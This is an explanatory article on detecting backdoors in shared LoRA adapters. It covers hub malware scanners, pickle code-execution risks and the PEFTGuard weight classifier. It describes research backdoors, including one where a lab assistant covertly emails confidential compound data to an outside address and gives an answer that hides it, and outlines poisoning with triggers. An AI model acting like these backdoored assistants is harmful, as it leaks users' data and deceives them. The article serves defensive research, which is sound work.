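# Scanning LoRA Adapters and Other Parameter-Efficient Modules for Backdoors

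## Adapters, backdoors and the question a scanner answers

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of numbers, called weights, that changes how a large neural network behaves. The network, called the base model, may be a language model such as Llama or Qwen or an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, and its own weights stay as its makers released them. Someone who wants the model to write better code, answer medical questions or draw in a certain style trains only the adapter, and anyone else can download it and attach it to their own copy of the base model. LoRA is one of a family of techniques called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which train a small number of weights and leave the rest alone.

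People share adapters on public hubs, mainly Hugging Face, and those who download one rarely know who made it. An adapter can contain a backdoor, which is behaviour its maker planted to appear only under a condition the maker chose. Scanning an adapter means judging whether it has a backdoor, ideally before anyone uses it.

### How LoRA changes a model

Most of the computation in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices of learned weights. Each layer has several of these matrices, or projections: query, key, value and output in the attention block, and (in most recent models) up, gate and down in the MLP block, also called the feed-forward block. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the change a new task requires is much simpler than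 the matrix it applies to.

Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and places two thin matrices beside it: $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, typically something like 8 or 16. An input vector $x$ goes through both routes and the layer adds the results:

$$h = Wx + \Delta W x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

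Here $\Delta W$ is the update, and $\alpha$ is a constant the trainer picks; dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $\Delta W$ is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. Afterward, the user can keep them separate from $W$, or add $\Delta W$ to $W$ once and run the sum as an ordinary weight matrix with no loss of speed, and can later subtract $\Delta W$ to recover $W$.

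A projection with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value projections at rank 4, and the checkpoint shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the company's PEFT library saves an adapter as a folder containing a weights file, a configuration file and a README, which isn't needed for loading. In the weights file, each $A$ and $B$ matrix has a name that gives its place in the model. For example, a name ending in `layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight` refers to the $A$ matrix of the query projection in layer 0. The library uses the safetensors format by default. Files in the older `.bin` format can hide ordinary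 malware, which is a different threat from a backdoor in the weights themselves.

The configuration file, `adapter_config.json`, normally holds the rank, $\alpha$, the list of adapted projections and the name of the base model. Computing $\Delta W$ requires $\alpha$ as well as the two matrices, because $BA$ alone does not determine the scale. Hugging Face recommends including the base model's name, but an adapter can load without it.

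### The relatives of LoRA

Several other PEFT methods turn up in the literature on scanning, and they differ in whether they leave a $\Delta W$ to examine.

| Method | How it differs from LoRA | Is there a ΔW? |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | Trains $B$ and $A$ on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight | Yes, from $BA$ |
| LoRA+ | Gives $B$ a much higher learning rate than $A$ | Yes, from $BA$ |
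| AdaLoRA | Stores three factors $P\Lambda Q$, with the strengths of the directions in $\Lambda$, and can vary the rank during training | Yes, from $P\Lambda Q$ |
| DoRA | Splits $W$ into column lengths and column directions, adds $BA$ to the directions and learns new lengths | Yes, but computing it takes $W$ and the stored lengths too |
| Soft prompts (prompt tuning) | Learns vectors that go in front of the user's input | No |
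| Prefixes (prefix tuning) | Learns vectors that go in front of the sequence inside the attention layers | No |

DoRA is the awkward one. Its final weights are

$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA\rVert_c}$$

where $m$ is the vector of learned lengths and the denominator contains the length of each column. The real change, $W' - W$, is generally not low-rank, and a scanner that reads only $B$ and $A$ reads part of it. Soft prompts and prefixes leave every matrix of the model untouched, so an analysis of $\Delta W$ has nothing to work on. (In papers from before 2021 "adapter" usually means a small extra layer between existing ones, which has no $\Delta W$ for an existing matrix either.)

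LoRA is by far the most common PEFT technique. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) sampled 20,834 model descriptions on the company's hub that mention exactly one PEFT technique, and 98.4% of them mention LoRA, although the company's library implements more than 40 techniques. A scanner for LoRA alone therefore covers most of what people upload, but an attacker can choose a rarer technique.

### Singular values

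Many of the scanners that read weights look at the singular values of $\Delta W$. A matrix acts on a vector by measuring how far the vector lies along certain input directions, stretching each of those components by some factor, and sending it out along a matching output direction. The stretch factors are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

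The $v_i$ are the input directions, the $u_i$ are the output directions and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix is.

Suppose one rank-2 update has singular values 9 and 1, and another has 5 and 5. In the first, the largest value is 90% of the total, so nearly all of the change is along a single direction. In the second, it is 50%. Entropy, $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is each value's share of the total, measures how evenly the total is spread. It is 0.47 bits for the first update and 1 bit for the second. Summaries like these are called spectral statistics. They depend only on the product $\Delta W$, which matters because many different pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same product.

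### How many adapters there are

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face in January 2024. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reported "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs" there by February 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the hub as a whole had passed 2 million public models in 2025.

*hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the hub, groups derivative models by the maker of the base model. It lists 94,320 adapters for Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's and 37,779 for those of Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The table's twenty organisations have 225,716 adapters in total. The table is undated, but Qwen's growth suggests that it dates from around May 2026. It lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives of every kind, while Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives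 151,448 and a growth of 180 to 210 repositories a day over the first seven months of the year. At that pace, the two figures are about three months apart, if both counts follow the same rules. Seven in ten of the Qwen derivatives in the table are adapters. If that share has held, the Qwen family alone gains roughly 125 to 150 adapters a day, too many to check by hand.

### Backdoors and triggers

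Suppose an adapter sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but its maker has trained it to answer "positive" whenever a review contains the trigger word "marzipan". On 1,000 ordinary reviews the adapter gets 940 right, so its clean accuracy is 94%, about the same as an adapter without the backdoor. The maker then adds "marzipan" to 200 negative reviews, and the adapter labels 190 of them positive, so its attack success rate is 95%. A user who tests the adapter on ordinary reviews sees only the 94% accuracy.

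In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted a product-placement backdoor in a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B, designed to make it mention Amazon when answering questions about OpenAI. The share of these answers that mentioned Amazon rose from 0% to 85%. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, the backdoored adapter scored 0.194, slightly below a clean adapter's 0.198 but still above the 0.174 of the base model alone. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers want the adapter to stay useful because useful adapters spread further. Good benchmark scores and a high download count are therefore no evidence of safety.

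A trigger need not be a word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics, cues in another language and vectors fed directly into the model, and treats triggers as conditional patterns. The survey separates backdoors from safety alignment drift, where fine-tuning makes a model generally more willing to answer harmful requests (or more prone to refuse harmless ones) without any trigger. A backdoor scanner may well pass an adapter that causes only this drift, which would be the correct result for a test that looks only for backdoors.

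### The threat model

An unknown author uploads an adapter for a base model that the defender trusts. In Sun and colleagues' version of this scenario, the attacker controls everything before the upload, including the training data, the PEFT method, the rank and the choice of base model. Afterward, the attacker cannot alter the defender's copy or interfere with the scan. The attacker does not have to be a skilled trainer. Liu and colleagues include an attacker who downloads another person's good adapter, adds a backdoor and uploads the result.

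Sun and colleagues assume the defender has the adapter file but no access to the training data, the trigger, the training settings or even the task the adapter is meant for. The defender must decide from the file alone whether the adapter is benign or backdoored. This is a narrower task than finding the trigger, and a scanner can do it without indicating what the backdoor does. Some defences need more than the file, such as the ability to run the base model with the adapter attached and watch its outputs. Anyone with the hardware can do that, but it takes more computation per adapter, and the defender still has to guess which inputs to try.

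### Scoring a scanner

Most scanners give each adapter a score, and a higher score means the adapter is more suspicious. If four benign adapters score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four backdoored ones score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then the backdoored adapter has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one backdoored and one benign adapter. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the proportion of pairs ranked correctly, here 15/16 or about 0.94. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

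To act on the scores, someone has to set a threshold. If the scanner flags every adapter that scores above 0.35, it catches all four backdoored adapters but also flags one of the four benign ones, a false positive rate of 25%. At a threshold of 0.65, it flags no benign adapters but misses one backdoored adapter. The AUROC is 0.94 in both cases because it measures how well the scores rank backdoored adapters above benign ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

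At the scale of a hub, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a hub holds 200,000 adapters and 200 of them carry backdoors. A scanner that catches all 200 and has a 1% false positive rate also flags 1,998 harmless adapters, so fewer than one in ten of the adapters it flags would have a backdoor.

### Easier than a whole model, and still hard

When a defender scans an adapter, the trusted base model serves as the clean original, and $\Delta W$ is exactly what the unknown author changed. A defender scanning a full model from an unknown source may have no clean original to compare it with, and a backdoor could be anywhere among billions of weights. Adapters that share a base can also be compared with one another because, as *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) observes, they all modify the same weights.

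Small files also make large reference collections practical. Sun and colleagues assembled 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters for training and testing detectors. Liu and colleagues report that a LoRA for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 MB and the full model 14 GB. At those sizes, 13,300 adapters would fill 133 GB of disk, and the same number of full models would fill 186 TB.

Some evidence also suggests that a backdoor leaves traces in particular parts of an adapter. Liu and colleagues put the same product-placement backdoor into a mathematics adapter, where it worked 92.5% of the time, and then deleted one group of matrices at a time. Deleting the feed-forward matrices cut the rate to 35%, while the score on the MathQA benchmark held at about 0.30, so the backdoor was partly separable from the useful skill. The experiment covered only one base model and an attacker who made no effort to spread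 the backdoor across the adapter, so the result suggests where to look but may not hold generally.

Low rank does not hinder an attacker, because a model needs to learn little to respond to a trigger. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, and according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

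A larger problem is that benign adapters vary widely. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected user-made LoRAs for a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and kept 958 after filtering. These differed widely in rank and in which parts of the model they changed. Filtering removed some adapters because their matrices did not fit the stated base model or contained extremely large values. A detector trained only on adapters that one laboratory made with one recipe may learn to recognise the recipe rather than the backdoor, so it matters which adapters are used to test it. In a closed-world test, the new adapters come from the same attacks and settings as the detector's training examples. In a zero-shot test, they come from an attack, dataset or adapter type that was absent from the training examples, which is much closer to the situation of someone who has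 downloaded a stranger's adapter.

An adapter's base model is less certain than the threat model assumes. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only 6 of 80 randomly sampled public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, passed the audit for their declared base. Of those that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model than the one the auditors specified, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they could have little effect. The auditors gathered their sample by searching the hub for model names, so some of the mismatches may reflect loose search results rather than false labels. A scanner's score means very little if the scanner compares an adapter with the wrong base model, or with reference adapters for the wrong one.

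Nobody has a reliable list of which public adapters are clean. Researchers can measure how often a scanner catches backdoors they planted themselves, but when it flags someone else's adapter, they often can't tell whether it has found a real backdoor or raised a false alarm. Attackers know which of their own adapters are backdoored, so they can run any published scanner on a draft, adjust the training, and upload the version that passes.

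## What malware scanning on model hubs checks and misses

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, so an adapter from an unknown author has gone through several checks before most users see it. These checks look mainly for ordinary malware, which is code that attacks the computer that opens the file. They catch some of it, but they do not look for backdoors in the weights.

### How loading a pickle runs code

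Saving a model means turning the Python objects that make it up into bytes. Python's built-in method for this is pickle, which according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, the library behind most published models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Most of these instructions put data on a stack. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function by name, and `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function.

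An ordinary PyTorch file also needs these instructions, to import a PyTorch function that rebuilds a matrix and call it on the stored numbers. But pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file may import, and Python has built-in functions, such as `exec`, that run text as code. An attacker can't put a new function in the file, but can include its code as text and a call to `exec` that runs it. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a harmless file that prints a message and then returns the data the user expected. In a real attack, the code could do whatever the user's account is allowed to do, and the model would still load and work.

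Malicious files don't have to look like full models. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository called `test-lora-weights` that contained two `.bin` files with LoRA names, each with a malicious pickle inside. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, collected environment variables (where programs often keep passwords) and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. The files behaved like working malware, although the repository's name suggests a test and this is one researcher's account.

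### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format contains no instructions to execute. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes its layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a JSON header, which lists the name, shape and position of each matrix, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. A program that loads the file reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, without importing or calling anything the file specifies. Hugging Face also cites an audit of the format by the security company Trail of Bits.

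Casey and colleagues note that some developers stay with pickle because safetensors cannot store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. This limitation hardly matters for someone who only wants to share a finished LoRA adapter, because the file needs neither.

### What the scanners on Hugging Face inspect

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub starts a scan at each commit (a saved change to a repository) and gives each file an "ok" or "infected" badge. The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face's documentation warns that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, although Cisco has announced an updated ClamAV engine with custom detection for the hub's files.

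A separate pickle import scan partly covers that gap. It reads the instructions in a pickle without executing them, lists every function the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face calls this "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgment to the user. The documentation also lists a scan for secrets, such as access keys uploaded by accident.

Outside companies add their own checks. Protect AI's Guardian tool catches exploits in pickle files, Keras library files and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for the company. JFrog's tool parses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether it is malicious, since some of it is harmless, according to the *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the target is models that execute code while they load. Since October 2025, the hub's file pages have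 also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware (VirusTotal, 2025).

### How much malicious code researchers found

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a mirror of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, where it examined 705,991 models. MalHug recovers the code hidden in a pickle without running it and traces where data would go, for example from environment variables to a network request. This avoids many of the false alarms that come from checking only imports. For example, Hugging Face labels the Python function `getattr` unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it among its 3,775 appearances in the models.

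MalHug found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close variant, and 15 used Keras's Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary functions. Some of the flagged code came from researchers testing an idea, so the number of real attacks is probably lower. No one knows how many malicious models MalHug missed, because there was no good collection of known ones to test it on.

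Casey and colleagues took the 4,023 most downloaded repositories as of March 2024 and found 22,834 model files in them. They classed 59% of the files as using an unsafe format, and the hub's scanner had flagged only 38% of those. Both figures depend on what counts as unsafe. Casey and colleagues include NumPy and ONNX files, which Zhao and colleagues consider safe from code injection, and the attack that Casey and colleagues devised for ONNX works only if the victim separately runs text stored in the file's metadata. Without these two formats, the unsafe share falls to 40% and the flagged share of it rises to 56%. (A flag here means that the hub reported the file's imports, many of which are harmless.)

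Casey and colleagues also loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated container and recorded the function and system calls each one made. The tracer flagged 86 files, and manual review cleared 72 of them. Of the 14 malicious files, nine opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. The other five opened a web browser or ran a trivial command, apparently as experiments.

The hub had since grown to 2.7 million models by April 2026, according to *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). The paper also cites a rise in monthly downloads of pickle repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025), which studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, found that 21% of models existed only as pickles.

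Newer uploads seem to use pickle less. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 9.3% of them, even counting repositories that also offered other formats. The two studies chose their repositories differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with pickle surviving largely in older models that people keep downloading.

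Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) and Applegate and Kellas report that researchers have also shown that malicious pickles can get past the scanners.

### A backdoored adapter goes through the scan

Even a better pickle scanner would not detect an adapter like the one in *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan trained it on about 200 synthetic examples for a language model that works as a pharmaceutical laboratory assistant and can send email. When a user's message contains confidential data about a drug compound, the model emails the data to an outside address, then gives a helpful answer that does not mention the email. The trigger is a topic, so testers have no secret password to find by chance. Kaplan used invented data and an email tool that sends nothing.

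In September 2026 Red Hat published *LoRA backdoor threat*, a reproduction by Mike Hepburn. He trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on 270 examples. Training took about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the adapter was about 35 MB. Of the 270 examples, 140 taught normal behaviour, including ordinary emails to colleagues, so the assistant remained useful.

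Hepburn compared the base model with and without the adapter on four prompts. The base model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter attached, it behaved properly on two control prompts, one of which asked for a routine email, but leaked the data on the two prompts with confidential content. Four prompts are far too few to estimate an attack success rate, but they show that a backdoor of this kind is easy to make. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides more systematic evidence of this. In that study, a small fraction of poisoned training examples was enough to reliably backdoor an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight model without hurting its performance on normal inputs.

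Suppose someone uploads Hepburn's adapter to Hugging Face as a safetensors file. The file consists almost entirely of 8.8 million four-byte numbers, which take up 35.2 MB. ClamAV finds no malware in it. The pickle import scan lists no imports because the file isn't a pickle. Guardian finds no exploit, and JFrog's tool finds no code to parse. The README and the configuration file are ordinary text. The adapter passes, which is the correct verdict on malware because loading the file is harmless.

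Even the address that receives the stolen data does not appear as text in the file. Training has adjusted the adapter's weights so that the model produces the address when the conversation turns to confidential compounds. A benign adapter with the same rank and projections could have an identical header and length, and differ only in its matrix values. A malware scanner has no rule for telling harmful values from harmless ones. The effect of these values depends on the base model and the user's message, neither of which is in the file.

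Hepburn goes further and claims that nobody can scan an adapter file for a backdoor triggered by a topic, because weights have no signature and an adapter is supposed to change the model's behaviour anyway. Hepburn's demonstration did not test this claim against any detector that reads weights, such as PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on adapter weights. Only testing can show how well such detectors work. Kaplan cites a theoretical result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some machine learning models can carry backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can read every weight. Kaplan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far this result applies to language models. The result also concerns what a very careful attacker could achieve, so a scanner might still catch an adapter made in six minutes.

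Both authors recommend watching what the model does, for example whether it emails an address that the user never mentioned. Both also have a commercial interest, since Red Hat's article promotes Red Hat's platform for deploying models, and Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors AI agents on users' computers. Their advice is sensible for a backdoor that has to send data somewhere. It would help much less against the product-placement backdoor of Liu and colleagues, which only changes the text of an answer and causes no suspicious email or network traffic.

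### Signatures and records of origin

If a scan can't settle whether an adapter is safe, a user might ask who made it. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their commits with a GPG key, a cryptographic key that only its owner should hold. A valid signature shows that the key's owner made the commit. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. A signature can help a user who already trusts an author rule out an impostor, but it gives no reason to trust an unknown author.

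Red Hat recommends further measures for organisations that use adapters:

- Keep approved adapters in a private registry, and identify each one by its SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Nobody can then swap the file unnoticed after someone has tested it.
- Record who trained the adapter, on which base model and with which data, and sign the record.
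- Test for unwanted actions before deployment, with prompts that contain confidential-looking material as well as prompts for the intended task.
- Switch off the loading of new adapters into a running server. In vLLM, a common program for serving models, this feature is off by default, and its source code warns that it is only for local development.

The last item matters because a hub scan covers only files on the hub. People also distribute adapters in container images and through cloud storage, and an attacker who can reach a server with this feature turned on can load an adapter directly.

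A signed record of the base model would also help with the mismatches in *Audit Before You Merge*, some of which involved adapters made for a neighbouring version of the same model. But as Kaplan points out, provenance only establishes who shipped something. A digest identifies a backdoored file as reliably as a clean one, and a dishonest author can sign a false account of the training data.

### Behavioural scans and backdoors in the wild

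Hugging Face's security documentation lists no scan that runs an adapter to see how the model behaves, or that analyses the adapter's weights for signs of a backdoor. Other hubs may differ, but there is no evidence that any of them runs either kind of scan.

Some third-party tools have begun to check adapters' numerical properties. Layerfault's *lora-anomaly-suite* is a tiny synthetic adapter on Hugging Face for testing a third-party scanner that has rules for unusual ranks and unusual weights. Other candidate rules, which Layerfault has yet to confirm, cover properties such as an update whose strength lies almost entirely in one direction. Layerfault built the adapter to trip these rules, so testing on it can show that a rule fires but not that the rule separates backdoored adapters from benign ones. Hepburn's adapter has an ordinary rank of 16, so a rule for unusual ranks should not flag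 it.

There also appears to be no documented case of a real attacker planting a behavioural backdoor in a publicly shared adapter. The public examples come from researchers. FriendliAI reproduces the model card of one adapter whose trigger is a common chat abbreviation. According to the card, its maker created the adapter for research on detecting backdoors. Ali's repository comes closest to a real attack, but its payload was ordinary malicious code.

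This absence is weak evidence that such adapters are rare. Researchers found dozens of models with malicious code because they had tools that could recognise it, but no one has reported a comparable search for behavioural backdoors across the hub. A victim would also be unlikely to notice a backdoor, since the model in Hepburn's demonstration answered normally each time it leaked data.

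## PEFTGuard: a classifier trained on adapter weights

To test how much an adapter's weights reveal about backdoors, Sun and colleagues trained thousands of adapters, more than half of them with backdoors. They then trained PEFTGuard, a neural network that labels an adapter "benign" or "backdoored" from its weights alone. PEFTGuard is a meta-classifier, meaning a classifier that takes other models' weights as input. It rarely misclassifies adapters made like its training examples. It does much worse on unfamiliar attacks, partly because its threshold for labeling an adapter "backdoored" is poorly set for them.

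### From an adapter file to a tensor

Sun and colleagues began with adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 12 layers. They plotted the query weights of benign and backdoored adapters using t-SNE, which represents long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and keeps similar lists close together. The two kinds of adapter separated to some extent in every layer, which suggested that a classifier could learn to tell them apart.

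Adapters have different ranks, so their $B$ and $A$ matrices have different shapes, and a network with a fixed input size cannot take them directly. PEFTGuard multiplies each pair to get $\Delta W$, whose shape depends only on the base model. $\Delta W$ is also the same for all pairs of $B$ and $A$ that represent the same weight update.

For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute $\Delta W$ for the query and value projections in each layer. This gives 64 matrices, each with 4096 rows and 4096 columns.
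2. Stack the matrices into a single block of 64 × 4096 × 4096 numbers, known as a tensor.
3. Feed the tensor to a convolutional layer, which passes small filters over the matrices and produces a much smaller output.
4. Feed that output to ordinary fully connected layers, which produce the verdict.

The tensor has 1,073,741,824 entries and takes up 4 GiB at four bytes each. That is eight times the size of the adapter's own matrices at rank 256 and 128 times their size at rank 16, although the tensor contains no extra information. The convolutional layer is needed because the tensor is so large. Without it, a fully connected first layer with 100 units would need more than 100 billion weights, far more than the model the adapter is for.

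Sun and colleagues tried simpler ways of shrinking the tensor, using adapters trained on a news dataset. When they averaged the values within regions of each matrix, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Keeping the largest value in each region gave 89%. The evidence of a backdoor may therefore lie in local patterns or in a few unusually large entries, which averaging would remove.

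Training on tensors this large is slow. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) could not fit 850 of them in memory at once and completed almost three passes over the set in 24 hours.

### PADBench, the collection of adapters

A meta-classifier needs labelled adapters to train on, and public hubs don't provide them, so Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a set of 13,300 adapters. The groups they list add up to 7,400 backdoored adapters and 5,900 benign ones. They made each adapter by fine-tuning a base model on a random sample from a dataset. For the backdoored adapters, they first poisoned 5% of the examples by inserting the trigger and the response the attacker wanted.

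| Attack | Trigger | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare, meaningless word at a random position | IMDB, AG News |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | IMDB, AG News, SQuAD |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | IMDB, AG News |
| StyleBkd | A biblical writing style | IMDB, AG News |
| Word trigger for toxic output | One very unusual word | toxic-backdoors-alpaca |
| Sentence trigger for toxic output | Varying sentences that name a certain football club | toxic-backdoors-hard |

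IMDB is a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the backdoor makes the model answer "positive". AG News is a set of news items labelled by topic, and the backdoor makes the model answer "World". SQuAD is a question-answering dataset. The two toxic sets train a model to follow general instructions but produce toxic text when the trigger is present.

The collection has 9,300 adapters for Llama-2-7B and 500 for each of eight other base models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures. Besides plain LoRA, it covers QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA.

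PADBench's adapters differ from those on a hub. More than half have rank 256, far above the 8 or 16 that people typically use. Most change only the query and value projections, some change other attention projections, and none changes the feed-forward (MLP) block. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the product-placement backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices. If an attacker adapted only those matrices, the standard version of PEFTGuard would have nothing to examine. PADBench also has no triggers that are topics, such as confidential data in Hepburn's demonstration.

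The backdoors also vary in strength. On IMDB, AG News and SQuAD, they work on 93% to almost 100% of triggered inputs, and the adapters do their normal tasks about as well as benign ones. On the harder toxic set, the average attack success rate is 93% for LoRA at rank 256 and 64% for LoRA+, but only 11% for AdaLoRA. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept the weak backdoors because a model that occasionally produces toxic text on command is still a risk.

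### Accuracy on familiar attacks

In the closed-world tests, Sun and colleagues typically split a group of 500 adapters into 400 for training, including some used to monitor progress, and 100 for testing. They trained each classifier three times and averaged the results.

PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% throughout. With LoRA on Llama-2-7B, it classified every adapter correctly on SQuAD and on both toxic datasets. Its lowest accuracy across the four text attacks was 98.3%, for InsertSent on AG News. The lowest across the five adapter methods was 98%, for DoRA, and the lowest across the seven language models was 98.3%, for RoBERTa-base. Accuracy was over 99% on adapters for the two models that handle images. Separate classifiers made no errors on adapters that changed only the query, key or value projection, or on those that changed all four attention projections.

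PEFTGuard needs few adapters to train on. On the harder toxic set, 100 were enough for 97% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.995, and 200 or more gave 100% accuracy.

These results are strong evidence that training on poisoned data leaves traces in the weights that a classifier can find, but they don't establish that the classifier recognises a working backdoor. A PEFTGuard classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters got 100% accuracy, although the backdoors in those adapters failed on nearly 90% of triggered inputs. It apparently responded to traces of the poisoned training data, whether or not the model had learned to respond to the trigger. This could be useful to a defender, since a failed backdoor is still a sign of bad intent, but it also makes the result depend more on how the adapters in the collection were made.

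The tests are too small to show whether PEFTGuard would be practical on a hub. A typical test set contains 50 benign adapters. Even if PEFTGuard flags none of them, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. All the benign adapters also come from one laboratory, so PEFTGuard might flag an adapter made elsewhere only because it is unusual.

### Comparison with older detectors

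MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), an older detector described in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), is also a meta-classifier, but it examines a model's outputs instead of its weights. The defender trains many small models for the same task as the suspect model, some benign and others with backdoors drawn from a broad random mix of attacks. The defender then gives every model the same few inputs and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. Training also adjusts the inputs to make the difference as clear as possible. With only ten inputs, MNTD achieved an average AUROC of 0.97 on image, speech, tabular and text tasks.

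Setting up the method requires a large number of models. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, gives 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models as an example. It also points out that a meta-classifier for one image dataset does not work for models trained on another.

Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four other detectors on RoBERTa-base adapters that classify film reviews. T-Miner and AttenTD had 50% accuracy. PICCOLO, which searches for words that the model is suspiciously sensitive to, reached 76%. MNTD reached 88%, with an AUROC of 0.937, and PEFTGuard reached about 98%.

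On the harder toxic set, where the model writes free text, MNTD was the only one of the four methods that could be applied. It performed close to chance, with 51% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.510, while PEFTGuard classified every adapter correctly. MNTD likely failed because a backdoored chat model behaves almost exactly like a benign one until it receives the trigger, and MNTD's inputs probably didn't contain the trigger. Backdoors are easier for MNTD to detect in a classifier with two possible answers, because small shifts in the classifier's confidence are simpler to measure.

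The comparison somewhat favors PEFTGuard. T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, AttenTD tries single words and so struggles with whole-sentence triggers, and MNTD was not designed for models that write free text. None of the four classifies adapters by their weights, so PEFTGuard had no direct competitor among them.

### New ranks and adapter types

Sun and colleagues trained a PEFTGuard classifier on LoRA adapters of rank 256 and tested it on other ranks to see whether it depends on details of its training examples. Accuracy was at least 98.7% for ranks 8 to 128, nearly 99% for ranks 512 and 1024, and 96% for rank 2048. The AUROC was never below 0.995. This is reassuring for defenders, since rank is among the easiest settings for an uploader to change.

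The same kind of classifier, trained only on LoRA adapters, was also at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA adapters. On AdaLoRA adapters, its accuracy was 50% and its AUROC was 0.000.

An AUROC of zero means that every benign adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but a defender would learn that AdaLoRA needs this only by testing the classifier on labelled AdaLoRA adapters.

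Because the classifier ranked every benign AdaLoRA adapter as more likely to be backdoored than every backdoored one, and there were equal numbers of each, an accuracy of exactly 50% implies that it gave them all the same verdict. A threshold between the two groups would have made every verdict wrong, for an accuracy of 0%.

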